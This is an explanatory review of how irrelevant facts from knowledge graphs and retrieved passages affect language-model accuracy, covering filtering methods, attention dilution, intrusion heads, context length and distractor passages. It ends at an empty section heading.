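# Filtering irrelevant facts out of the external knowledge given to language models

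## What it means to give a language system outside facts

In research on language systems, external knowledge means facts that a model receives from outside both its input text and its trained weights (the numbers a neural network learns during training). The facts may come from a database or a collection of documents. Researchers supply them because no training set covers everything a task may require, and because a database is easier to correct than a network. But a source large enough to be useful also returns many irrelevant facts for almost any case. A relevance filter is any procedure that keeps some of the candidate facts for a case and drops the rest. How much a system needs one depends on how irrelevant facts affect its answers, which researchers have studied in natural language inference, games and, more recently, question answering with large language models.

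### Two kinds of task

In natural language inference (NLI), also known as textual entailment, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A farmer is ploughing a field" entails "A person is working outdoors" and contradicts "The farmer is asleep in bed". The hypothesis "The farmer is about to sow wheat" would be labelled neutral, since it may or may not be true.

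The standard here is a sensible reader's judgement, which is looser than logical proof. The premise and hypothesis about the farmer share no content words, but a reader connects them by knowing that farmers are people, ploughing is work and fields are outdoors. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) drew on such knowledge to build SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers the captions of photographs and asked for new captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, using only the original caption "and what you know about the world".

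A neural network can learn some of that knowledge from a large set of training examples, but not all of it. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, give the example of a premise about a lady in a wheat field and a hypothesis about a person in a corn field. The two contradict each other, but a model trained without examples that contain both "wheat" and "corn" has little basis for recognizing the contradiction.

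In a decision task, the system chooses actions, often one at a time, and is scored on the outcome. In a text game, for example, the game describes a room, the player issues a command, and the game responds with a new description. Researchers generate many of these games with the software introduced in *TextWorld* (2018). *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) uses it to build a kitchen that the player has to tidy. An apple lies on the table, and the player earns a point by putting it in the refrigerator.

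The player in such experiments is usually a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects. It is trained to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows nothing about apples can still find the refrigerator by trying every container in turn, but each wrong guess uses up a move, and having the right fact could let it skip the search.

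### Knowledge graphs

Much of the early work took its facts from knowledge graphs, which store concepts as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges. Each fact is a triple of concept, relation, concept. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). The farmer example needs something like (farmer, IsA, person). The kitchen game needs (apple, AtLocation, refrigerator), which ConceptNet contains.

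Three graphs come up again and again in this literature. Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions Domain*, compared their sizes before choosing among them:

| Graph | Concepts or entities | Relation types | Facts | What the facts are about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 1.1 million | 40 | 3.15 million | Everyday common sense: where things are, what they are for, what they are part of |
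| WordNet | 155,000 | 16 | 117,000 | Word meanings: synonyms, opposites, broader and narrower terms |
| DBpedia | 5 million | 1,100 | 33 million | Named people, places and works, taken from the fact boxes of Wikipedia articles |

The last column matters more than the counts. DBpedia is by far the largest of the three. It records that Barack Obama's spouse is Michelle Obama, but facts of that type do not establish that a field is outdoors. WordNet can link a dog to the broader class of canids, but it contains much less about where people keep apples.

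The counts need some care. WordNet's *wnstats* page for version 3.0 lists 155,287 distinct word strings and 117,659 "synsets", which are groups of words that share a meaning. The 117,000 "facts" in the comparison are therefore almost certainly synsets rather than links between them. ConceptNet is also bigger than the table indicates. Speer and colleagues put the full multilingual graph at over 21 million edges and 8 million nodes, roughly 1.5 million of them English. DBpedia has grown a great deal, and OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* gives 1.32 billion triples and 33.3 million entities. The triples include about 137 million links that only equate one entry with another, so the total is not comparable with the 2018 figure.

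ConceptNet can return irrelevant facts because its nodes are, by design, mostly plain words with their different meanings kept together. Speer and colleagues give the example of "lead", which has a single node for all its senses. This makes it easy to match a sentence to the graph, because ordinary text is ambiguous in the same way, but a lookup on the farmer's "field" can also return facts about fields of study.

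### Putting facts into a model

The three main ways to get a fact from a store into a model use different parts of the system to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

The oldest approach turns facts into engineered features, which are numbers that a designer has decided in advance to compute. Chen and colleagues use WordNet to calculate five of them for every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word. Synonyms score 1 on the first feature, and opposites such as "wet" and "dry" score 1 on the second. The third applies when the hypothesis word is a broader term for the premise word, and its value is $1 - n/8$, where $n$ is the number of steps between them in WordNet's hierarchy. "Dog" and "canid" are one step apart and score 0.875, while "dog" and "carnivore" are two steps apart and score 0.75. The fourth feature is the same measure in the opposite direction, and the fifth is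 1 for words such as "dog" and "wolf" that share a broader term without being synonyms.

These numbers enter the network at several points. The first is alignment, where the model works out which words of the two sentences belong together. The alignment score for premise word $i$ and hypothesis word $j$ is

$$e_{ij} = a_i^{\top} b_j + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}(r_{ij}),$$

that is, the similarity of the two words' vectors plus a fixed bonus $\lambda$ whenever any of the five features in $r_{ij}$ is not zero. No concept from outside the two sentences ever enters the model. Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues (2019), in *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that this restricted set of relations keeps down the amount of irrelevant knowledge, at the price of tying the system to WordNet.

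Their own system matches terms in the premise and hypothesis to ConceptNet nodes, gathers the neighbouring nodes and trims the result to a contextual subgraph for that sentence pair. A graph convolutional network, which computes a new vector for each node by combining the vectors of its neighbours, then condenses the subgraph into a single vector $g$. A separate text model produces a vector $t$ from the sentences, and a classifier receives the two concatenated, as $[t; g]$. This allows a concept that neither sentence mentions to link them. The network may learn which nodes to give more weight, but only if doing so improves its predictions on the training data. The kitchen-game agent works similarly, with a graph that changes as the game goes on.

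The simplest way to give a large language model outside facts is to write them into the prompt. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) takes this approach. For the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?" the prompt contains the string "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)", with one triple to a line and the question underneath. A sentence at the top introduces the triples as facts "meaningful to answer the question", which may be untrue if the selection has gone wrong. The method needs no training, so it works with any off-the-shelf model, but this also means the model isn't trained on the task to ignore bad facts.

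### Retrieval

The first step, retrieval, finds candidate facts. In a document collection this is a search problem, but in a knowledge graph it can be as simple as looking up each concept in the input text and taking the triples attached to it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave the combination of search and text generation its name, usually shortened to RAG. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network turns each chunk $z$ into a vector $d(z)$, and another turns the question $x$ into a vector $q(x)$. The retriever ranks chunks by the inner product of the two vectors and assigns each a probability proportional to $\exp(d(z)^{\top} q(x))$. The system joins each top-ranked chunk to the question, passes the result to a generator and weights the generator's outputs by those probabilities.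 Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the network that encodes the question.

The term RAG is now used more loosely. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) describes it simply as a retriever combined with a generator, which gives a language model up-to-date knowledge without necessarily retraining it. This usually means placing retrieved passages in the prompt before the model answers. In "agentic" RAG, the model writes its own search queries and can search again after reading the results.

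The alternative is closed-book answering, where the model relies on its trained weights alone. Lewis and colleagues compared the two on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark. Their best RAG system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters and 36.6% for a version of that model with extra training. So outside facts can improve accuracy a lot, even when the retriever is far from perfect.

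### On the topic, but no help

A retriever of this kind looks for passages that resemble the question, using resemblance as a proxy for usefulness. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to a 1971 paper by William Cooper, who separated topical relevance (whether a document is about the subject of the query) from utility (whether it helps the person who asked). Search researchers have mostly studied topical relevance because it is easier to label and measure.

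Knowledge graphs such as Wikidata show the gap. Baek and colleagues took the entity "Poseidon" from one question, looked it up in Wikidata, and found 60 triples. All of them concerned Poseidon, but most, such as those giving a genre or a publication date, did not help answer the question. In one of their test sets, 27% of the questions had more than 1,000 triples attached. A fact or passage that resembles the question without helping to answer it is a topical distractor. In the farmer example, a triple saying that farmers own tractors would be a distractor, as would a triple saying that apples are red in the apple example. In a game, which facts are useful also changes during play. Once the apple is in the refrigerator, the fact about where apples belong no longer helps.

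For language models there is now a direct way to measure usefulness. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage $d$ for a model $L$ on a question $q$ as

$$u(d; L, q) = \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, d)) - \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, \varnothing)),$$

the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage at all. A positive value means that the passage helped. A negative value means that it turned a right answer into a wrong one. For a passage to help, the model must lack the knowledge already, the passage must contain something relevant, and the model must be able to make use of it. A perfectly relevant passage therefore scores zero if the model knew the answer anyway.

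Usefulness therefore depends on the model as well as the question. When the same researchers identified the helpful passages separately for four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each model did best with its own set. They acknowledge that the definition tests passages one at a time, so it misses cases where a question needs two passages that are useless separately.

### A warning from 2020

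In their paper on the kitchen game, Murugesan and colleagues write that external knowledge can bring in useful information, but that this "must be balanced by the context-specific relevance of the new information". Otherwise, they warn, there is a very high danger of "overwhelming the agent/algorithm with too much information", and the system will make poor decisions and perform badly.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it in 2020 was thin, so it is best read as a claim to be tested. The warning cites two NLI papers. Kapanipathi and colleagues tested only trimmed graphs, so their results cannot show that trimming helped. Wang and colleagues compared larger graphs with smaller ones, but found a clear penalty for the largest only when the model had no access to the text itself. Murugesan and colleagues offer "overwhelmed" as an explanation for a disappointing score in the game experiments,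 and introduce it with "we believe". A follow-up, *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020), raises the same worry as a reason for keeping only links between objects and containers.

The wording also conflates the amount of information with its relevance. A hundred relevant triples might overwhelm a small model, and a single misleading one might cause a large one to answer incorrectly. Limiting the number of facts would address the first problem but do little for the second. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the relevance of the facts while holding their number fixed, or the reverse. It also has to test the same system with no outside facts, to show whether the added facts lower its score or just help less than well-filtered facts would.

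## How irrelevant facts lower accuracy

Researchers have offered several explanations of how irrelevant facts lower a system's accuracy. Some apply to networks that condense a graph into a vector, and others to language models that read facts in a prompt. The evidence ranges from simple arithmetic to experiments on individual parts of a network.

### Candidate growth

Graph lookups can bring in many irrelevant facts because they grow so quickly. Wang and colleagues measured this growth on SciTail, a set of NLI sentence pairs about science. The average premise has 19 words and matched 9 concepts in ConceptNet. One-hop expansion, which adds every graph neighbour of those concepts, raised the average to 369 concepts. For hypotheses, it rose from 6 to 312. (The premise figure is 369 in the paper's results table but 326 in its text. With either figure, the premise graph becomes at least 36 times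 larger.) Common words can add far more concepts than average. For example, "girl" alone has over 1,000 neighbours in ConceptNet, according to Kapanipathi and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also built graphs that added a concept only if it lay on a path between two concepts already in the premise. These graphs averaged 23 concepts per premise. So of the 360 or so neighbours that one-hop expansion adds, only about 14 connect two concepts in the premise. Most of the others are probably useless, though some might match something in the hypothesis.

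A larger graph does not always lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that when the classifier was given no text, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 68.2% with the largest graphs, but was 71.7% with 23-concept graphs. When the classifier was also given the sentences, all three versions scored about 87%. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise and the number of concepts may have caused the drop, but expanding the graphs changed both at once, so the effect of each is unclear.

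### Dilution

A graph network has to condense any number of nodes into a fixed-length vector, and the simplest way is to average them. If 3 nodes are useful, they make up 33% of an average of 9 nodes but only 0.8% of an average of 369. This happens even if the other nodes aren't misleading. A later layer can amplify a weak signal, but it will also amplify whatever variation the other 366 nodes contribute.

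Besides averaging, the graph model that Wang and colleagues used also takes a maximum, keeping the largest value found in any node for each coordinate of the vector. It therefore keeps an unusually large value from a useful node however many other nodes there are. But this helps only if useful nodes have such values. If their values were distributed like those of the other nodes, the chance that one of the 3 useful nodes supplied the maximum for a given coordinate would be 3/369, the same 0.8%.

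Kapanipathi and colleagues add the node vectors up instead. A sum keeps the useful vectors at full size but also accumulates the irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant vectors point in unrelated directions, their total grows roughly with the square root of their number, so going from 6 to 366 of them makes the noise about 8 times larger. If they share a direction, the noise becomes 61 times larger. The model can partly avoid this because it keeps two extra vectors that connect directly to the concepts mentioned in the premise and in the hypothesis.

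The arithmetic is certain, but its role in the measured drop is inferred. The graph model in that experiment used an average, a maximum and attention, which gives some nodes more weight than others.

### How far attention escapes dilution

An attention mechanism gives each item a score $e_i$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, so that item $i$ gets weight $\exp(e_i)/\sum_k \exp(e_k)$. The weights always add up to 1. If a useful item scores 3 points above each of $n$ equal rivals, its weight is

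$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + n},$$

which is 0.69 for $n = 9$ and 0.06 for $n = 300$. That is still dilution, although 0.06 is about 19 times what the item would get from a plain average of 301.

Attention is different because the network learns the scores. To hold a weight $w$ against $n$ rivals, the useful item needs a score lead of $\ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, which grows slowly with $n$. Keeping the weight at 0.69 against 300 rivals takes a lead of 6.5 instead of 3. Training can produce a larger lead if the training data reward it and the network can distinguish the useful item from its rivals.

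*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight at the standard softmax setting lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is now the total number of items. For a fixed $\delta$, every weight, including the largest, therefore shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The paper also proves that the score difference has such a bound in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as long as the vocabulary is finite.

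The bound matters in practice only if $\delta$ is small. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average $\delta$ across attention heads (the units that carry out attention) was 5.7 when measured on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With that spread, no single token can get more than about 7% of a head's attention. But the widest spread in the same model was 14.8, which lets one token get more than 99%. So some heads can pick out a single item from a long text, even though a typical head can't.

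They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The three larger sizes were outside its training range, and a network trained on hundreds of candidates might well learn larger leads. For a prompt with a handful of facts, the theorem doesn't imply that the model must make errors.

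### Altered meaning

Added facts can also do harm by changing what a sentence appears to mean. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *K-BERT*, call this "knowledge noise", which they define as the risk that too much added knowledge "may divert the sentence from its correct meaning".

One system inserts facts, stored as triples, directly into the text that BERT, an early pre-trained language model, takes as input. For example, the sentence "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" can be combined with three true facts: Cook is the CEO of Apple, Beijing is the capital of China, and Beijing is a city. Inserting these facts after the words they describe produces "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". This puts "Apple" instead of "Cook" next to "is visiting". Because BERT lets every word influence every other, "China" can also alter the network's representation of "Apple",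 which is unrelated to it.

To counter this, K-BERT numbers the words of the original sentence as if nothing had been inserted, so that "is" still comes directly after "Cook". It also adds a "visible matrix" $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax. The entry for two words is 0 if they belong to the same branch of the expanded sentence and $-\infty$ if they don't, which makes the attention weight between them zero. "Apple" can still influence the representation of "Cook", and through it the rest of the sentence, but "Apple" and "China" can't attend to each other directly.

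To test whether the noise was real, Liu and colleagues removed the matrix from K-BERT. Without it, K-BERT did worse than BERT with no added facts on a task of choosing the best answer to a legal question. Even the complete system scored only slightly higher than BERT, 87.5% against 86.4% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Removing the matrix also exposes the sentence to relevant and irrelevant facts alike, so the test shows that badly inserted facts can hurt performance, but not that irrelevant facts in particular do.

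Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, built an English version of K-BERT that adds facts from Wikidata, chosen by their similarity to the sentence. On sorting news articles into four categories, BERT alone averaged 94.60% accuracy over ten random seeds, and the version with automatically chosen facts averaged 94.65%, which was not a significant difference. Facts picked by hand raised accuracy to 95.24%.

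Bhana and van Zyl attribute the gap between automatic and manual selection to noise. But the automatically selected facts neither helped nor measurably lowered accuracy here. The manual result may also overstate how much the facts help. A typical choice was to add "football club" to an article that mentions Manchester United, which nearly states the correct category, since sport is one of the four. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, even manually selected facts made no difference.

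### Interference inside a transformer

Accuracy scores don't reveal what irrelevant text does inside a model. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced its effects through five open language models. They start from a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and record the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into the word's probability. They then put other text in front of the prompt and record the score again. The added text falls into five classes, with two examples for the irrelevant one:

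| Class | Text placed before the prompt | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden: contains the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual: gives a wrong answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related: same relation, different subject | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
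| Random: a word or string with no statement | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

When the score of "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds relative to a word whose score is unchanged fall by a factor of about ten. The longer sentence about computers was therefore nearly as damaging as the false claim about Munich.

These figures come from a single prompt, however. Averages over a whole set of factual prompts are less dramatic. They also show why the score of the correct answer can mislead when taken by itself, since irrelevant text may lower the scores of its rivals too:

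| Model | Short text: correct answer's score | Short text: lead over best rival | Paragraph: correct answer's score | Paragraph: lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

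In Llama, a short irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's score by 1.45 points but reduced its lead over other answers by only 0.28 points. In Qwen, the short text helped. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens reduced the lead in all five models.

Kukreja and colleagues traced how the network processes the text to find out where the loss of accuracy comes from. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Its attention heads move information between positions, and its MLPs process each position separately. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position.

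The MLPs first add associated information to the vectors for "Germany" and "Computers". The irrelevant sentence barely changes the amount added to "Germany", so the model still has access to its information about the country.

Next, "parroting" heads carry words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the information at one word's position with another word's, while keeping the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the replacement word.

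Other heads, in the middle layers, pick out text that could answer the question. They give about 1% of their attention to unrelated text and 19–27% to a correct answer in a matching phrase. Yet the irrelevant text still lowers the correct answer's score. The researchers then replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the network, at the last position, with outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41–90% of the lost score in four of the models, but in Qwen it restored none of the loss from long paragraphs. Stopping the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text restored almost nothing, so its influence must already have reached them by another route.

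The last step was to look for the individual heads involved. For each head $h$ they calculated an intrusion score,

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \,\max\left(0,\; c_i^{\text{alone}} - c_i^{\text{irr}}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to the irrelevant text in example $i$. The two $c_i$ terms are the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's score, first for the prompt alone and then with the irrelevant text added. A head ranks high if it attends to the irrelevant text and at the same time gives the right answer less support. The top-ranked ones are the "intrusion heads", and most of them sit in the last third of the network.

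The researchers split the output of each of these heads into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else. The first part raises the scores of words such as "computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The score of "Berlin" falls because of the second part, where the question now contributes less to the right answer.

The drop in accuracy looks a lot like an effect of diluted attention, but dilution probably isn't the full explanation. Attention weights sum to 1, so any attention a head puts on irrelevant text must come from other tokens. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from the marker at the start of the text and very little from the question.

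The intrusion heads cause part of the loss. Restoring the outputs of the top twenty to their values without the irrelevant text recovered 24% of the score lost to short texts in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with twenty random heads recovered less than 5% in each model. Stopping the intrusion heads from attending to the added text also recovered part of the accuracy lost on question-answering and maths tests. In Llama and Mistral, though, most of the loss evidently arises outside these heads.

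Irrelevant facts can greatly lower accuracy on complete tasks. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two supporting passages, the researchers kept both passages in the prompt and added paragraphs that didn't help. Llama's accuracy was 68% with no added paragraphs, 70% with two, 44% with four and 18% with eight. Replacing the whole vector at the last position with one from a clean run reversed most of this kind of loss. That result reveals little about where the loss originates, because only two of Llama's 32 layers were left to run, and by then the clean vector probably contains most of the answer.

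The five models date from 2019 to 2024, and none has more than about 8 billion parameters. In one of the tests, larger models of the same generation also lost accuracy when a single irrelevant sentence was added to a maths problem. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 57.8% to 40.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 90% to 84%. The analysis of individual heads didn't cover these larger models, and it may not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

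### Length without distraction

Some of the harm blamed on irrelevant content may come simply from adding more text. Kukreja and colleagues found signs of this when they compared irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length. The irrelevant sentences still boosted words like "computers", but the difference in support for the correct answer shrank considerably.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length by adding up to 30,000 tokens of filler to short maths, general-knowledge and programming problems, between the information needed for the answer and the question. They also asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word, to check that they could still find them. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite both for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge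 problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

Essays used as filler might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler completely, so that the model could attend only to the information and the question, and the filler only put more distance between the two. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on maths and 21.1 on general knowledge, and Mistral's fell by 15.1 and 11.8. Neither dilution nor distraction can explain these losses. Du and colleagues connect them to earlier work on how models learn about position, which found that training introduces a bias.

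Commercial models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on maths. However, a Claude model lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but 6 or fewer on each of the other tasks.

Prompt length, rather than irrelevance, could plausibly explain the loss of accuracy when a system fills its prompt with dozens of documents, but this is less plausible when it adds only a few triples or a single sentence. With the shortest masked filler, 3,750 tokens, Llama lost only 1.7 points on maths, though it lost 11.3 on general knowledge. The irrelevant sentences in the intrusion study had about 12 tokens, and their effect on the correct answer's score stopped growing at around 50 tokens. A fair test of irrelevant facts still needs a comparison with neutral text of equal length.

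### Displacement

Added facts can also displace more useful text, most directly when a model accepts a limited number of tokens and the system cuts off the rest. Bhana and van Zyl capped news articles at 128 tokens, so inserted facts could displace the end of an article. When they inserted facts only where there was room, average accuracy went from 94.65% to 94.69%, a difference well within the variation between runs. With hand-picked facts, it went from 95.24% to 95.23%. This kind of displacement therefore did little harm, even under a tight limit.

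Retrieved passages can also displace the model's own knowledge, and here the reported effect is enormous. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known people and places. The system prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, it answered correctly in 0 of 147 runs. It declined to answer in every one of them, although it knew most of the answers:

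| Instruction | Passages in the prompt | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the context | Three retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Answer only from the context | Three true but off-topic | 0% | 100% |
| Answer from your own knowledge | None | 83.7% | 0% |

The second row measures how well the model follows its instruction, under which it should decline when the passages don't contain the answer, so it doesn't show how much harm irrelevant passages do. Comparing it with the third row doesn't isolate the effect of the passages either, because the instruction also changed. Fasolino acknowledges that the two conditions aren't strictly matched.

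Two more conditions would separate the effect of the strict instruction from that of the off-topic passages. One would keep the instruction and supply no passages. If the model still declined every time, the passages would have contributed nothing to the zero score. The other would supply the passages but let the model use its own knowledge, so any drop below 83.7% would be due to the passages. The intrusion study gives a rough idea of what to expect, since it used the base version of the same model without such an instruction. Short irrelevant text reduced the correct answer's lead by 0.28 points on average, which would change some answers but far from all. The instruction therefore probably caused most of the drop to zero.

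A system that always retrieves something will sometimes retrieve the wrong thing. Fasolino found eight questions that the model answered correctly without passages but missed with the retrieved ones, and the search had failed in all eight cases. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "the San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with three.

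## Which irrelevant facts do the most harm

In most experiments so far, an irrelevant fact does the most harm when it offers the model a plausible wrong answer, as when a failed search returns a passage about the right person in the wrong year. Text about an unrelated subject does fairly little harm.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with school arithmetic in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 word problems that the models of the time could usually solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. One problem, for example, asks for Jessica's age and gives her age relative to Claire's, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. They varied the added sentence to produce 58,052 problems and tested models on a sample of 4,000.

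OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the same problems with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every added sentence in the sample. The size of this drop should be interpreted with some care, because Shi and colleagues had chosen problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. This made the starting score so high that almost any change to the wording would have lowered it.

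The comparison between different kinds of sentence doesn't have this problem:

| What varied in the added sentence | Close to the problem | Far from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Person mentioned (a relative or neighbour of a character, or a new name) | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Size of the number | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. A common error was to calculate with the number from that sentence. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model applied the ten months to the soap and calculated a yearly cost of $960 instead of $48.

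Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. But prompting doesn't always help. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a prompting method meant to counter random documents raised the scores of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, on seven tests and lowered them on four. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control the distractors exactly. They found that irrelevant context affected both the steps that models chose and their arithmetic.

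### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Shi and colleagues sorted sentences by features they had picked in advance. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, instead score each passage by how a model reacts to it. They give the model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to answer only from the passage, or to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

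$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p),$$

the probability that the model fails to decline. A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly declines, as it should, and a score near 1 means that it is about to answer from a passage that has no answer in it. The score is cheap to compute, since it needs only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" and the model doesn't have to write anything.

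This works only if the passage is truly irrelevant, so Amiraz and colleagues discard any passage that contains the correct answer or from which an NLI model can infer it.

A high score can also mean that the model is bad at following instructions. Falcon-3-3B, for example, often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so nearly every passage got a high score. A model might also ignore the instruction and answer from memory. For these reasons, the researchers use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

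To see whether the score predicts real errors, they added irrelevant passages to prompts that already contained the gold passage. A passage counted as "hard" if it scored above 0.8 for the model in question and "weak" if it scored below 0.2. The table shows each model's accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, and how many percentage points it lost when one distractor was added. The losses are averages over both orders of the two passages, and the smallest models come first:

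| Model | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 6 to 12 points even though the prompt contained the correct answer. Weak distractors lowered them by at most 5.4 points.

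One of the hard passages shows how they can mislead a model. The question is when the anime series One Piece first aired on Cartoon Network, and the gold passage gives April 2005. The distractor, from the same Wikipedia article, gives September 29, 2007 as the date when episodes dubbed by another company began running on Cartoon Network. All seven models gave this distractor the maximum score of 1.0. With both passages in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date.

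Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor. On average, the most distracting kind proposed a wrong answer in tentative terms, such as that the pyramids "may have been built" in a particular way. The least distracting kind discussed a closely related topic without answering the question. So a wrong answer seems to mislead a model more than a related topic does.

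Related text can even help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B continued the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When the phrase came after a sentence stating that Russians mainly speak Russian, the model's top choices changed to "Spanish" and similar words. The sentence about Russia makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language, though it doesn't contain the answer itself.

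A stronger retriever may return fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones that remain are harder for the language model to reject. The irrelevant passages that a retriever ranked highest were the most distracting on average. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-scores the retrieved passages, made the irrelevant ones among the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both models rank highly probably looks a lot like an answer.

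The scores of different models correlate strongly, so a passage that is more distracting than others for one model is usually more distracting for another too. The correlation is between rankings, though, and the scores themselves can differ widely. A passage that wrongly links a Willie Nelson song to "Smokey and the Bandit II" scored 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Do random passages help?

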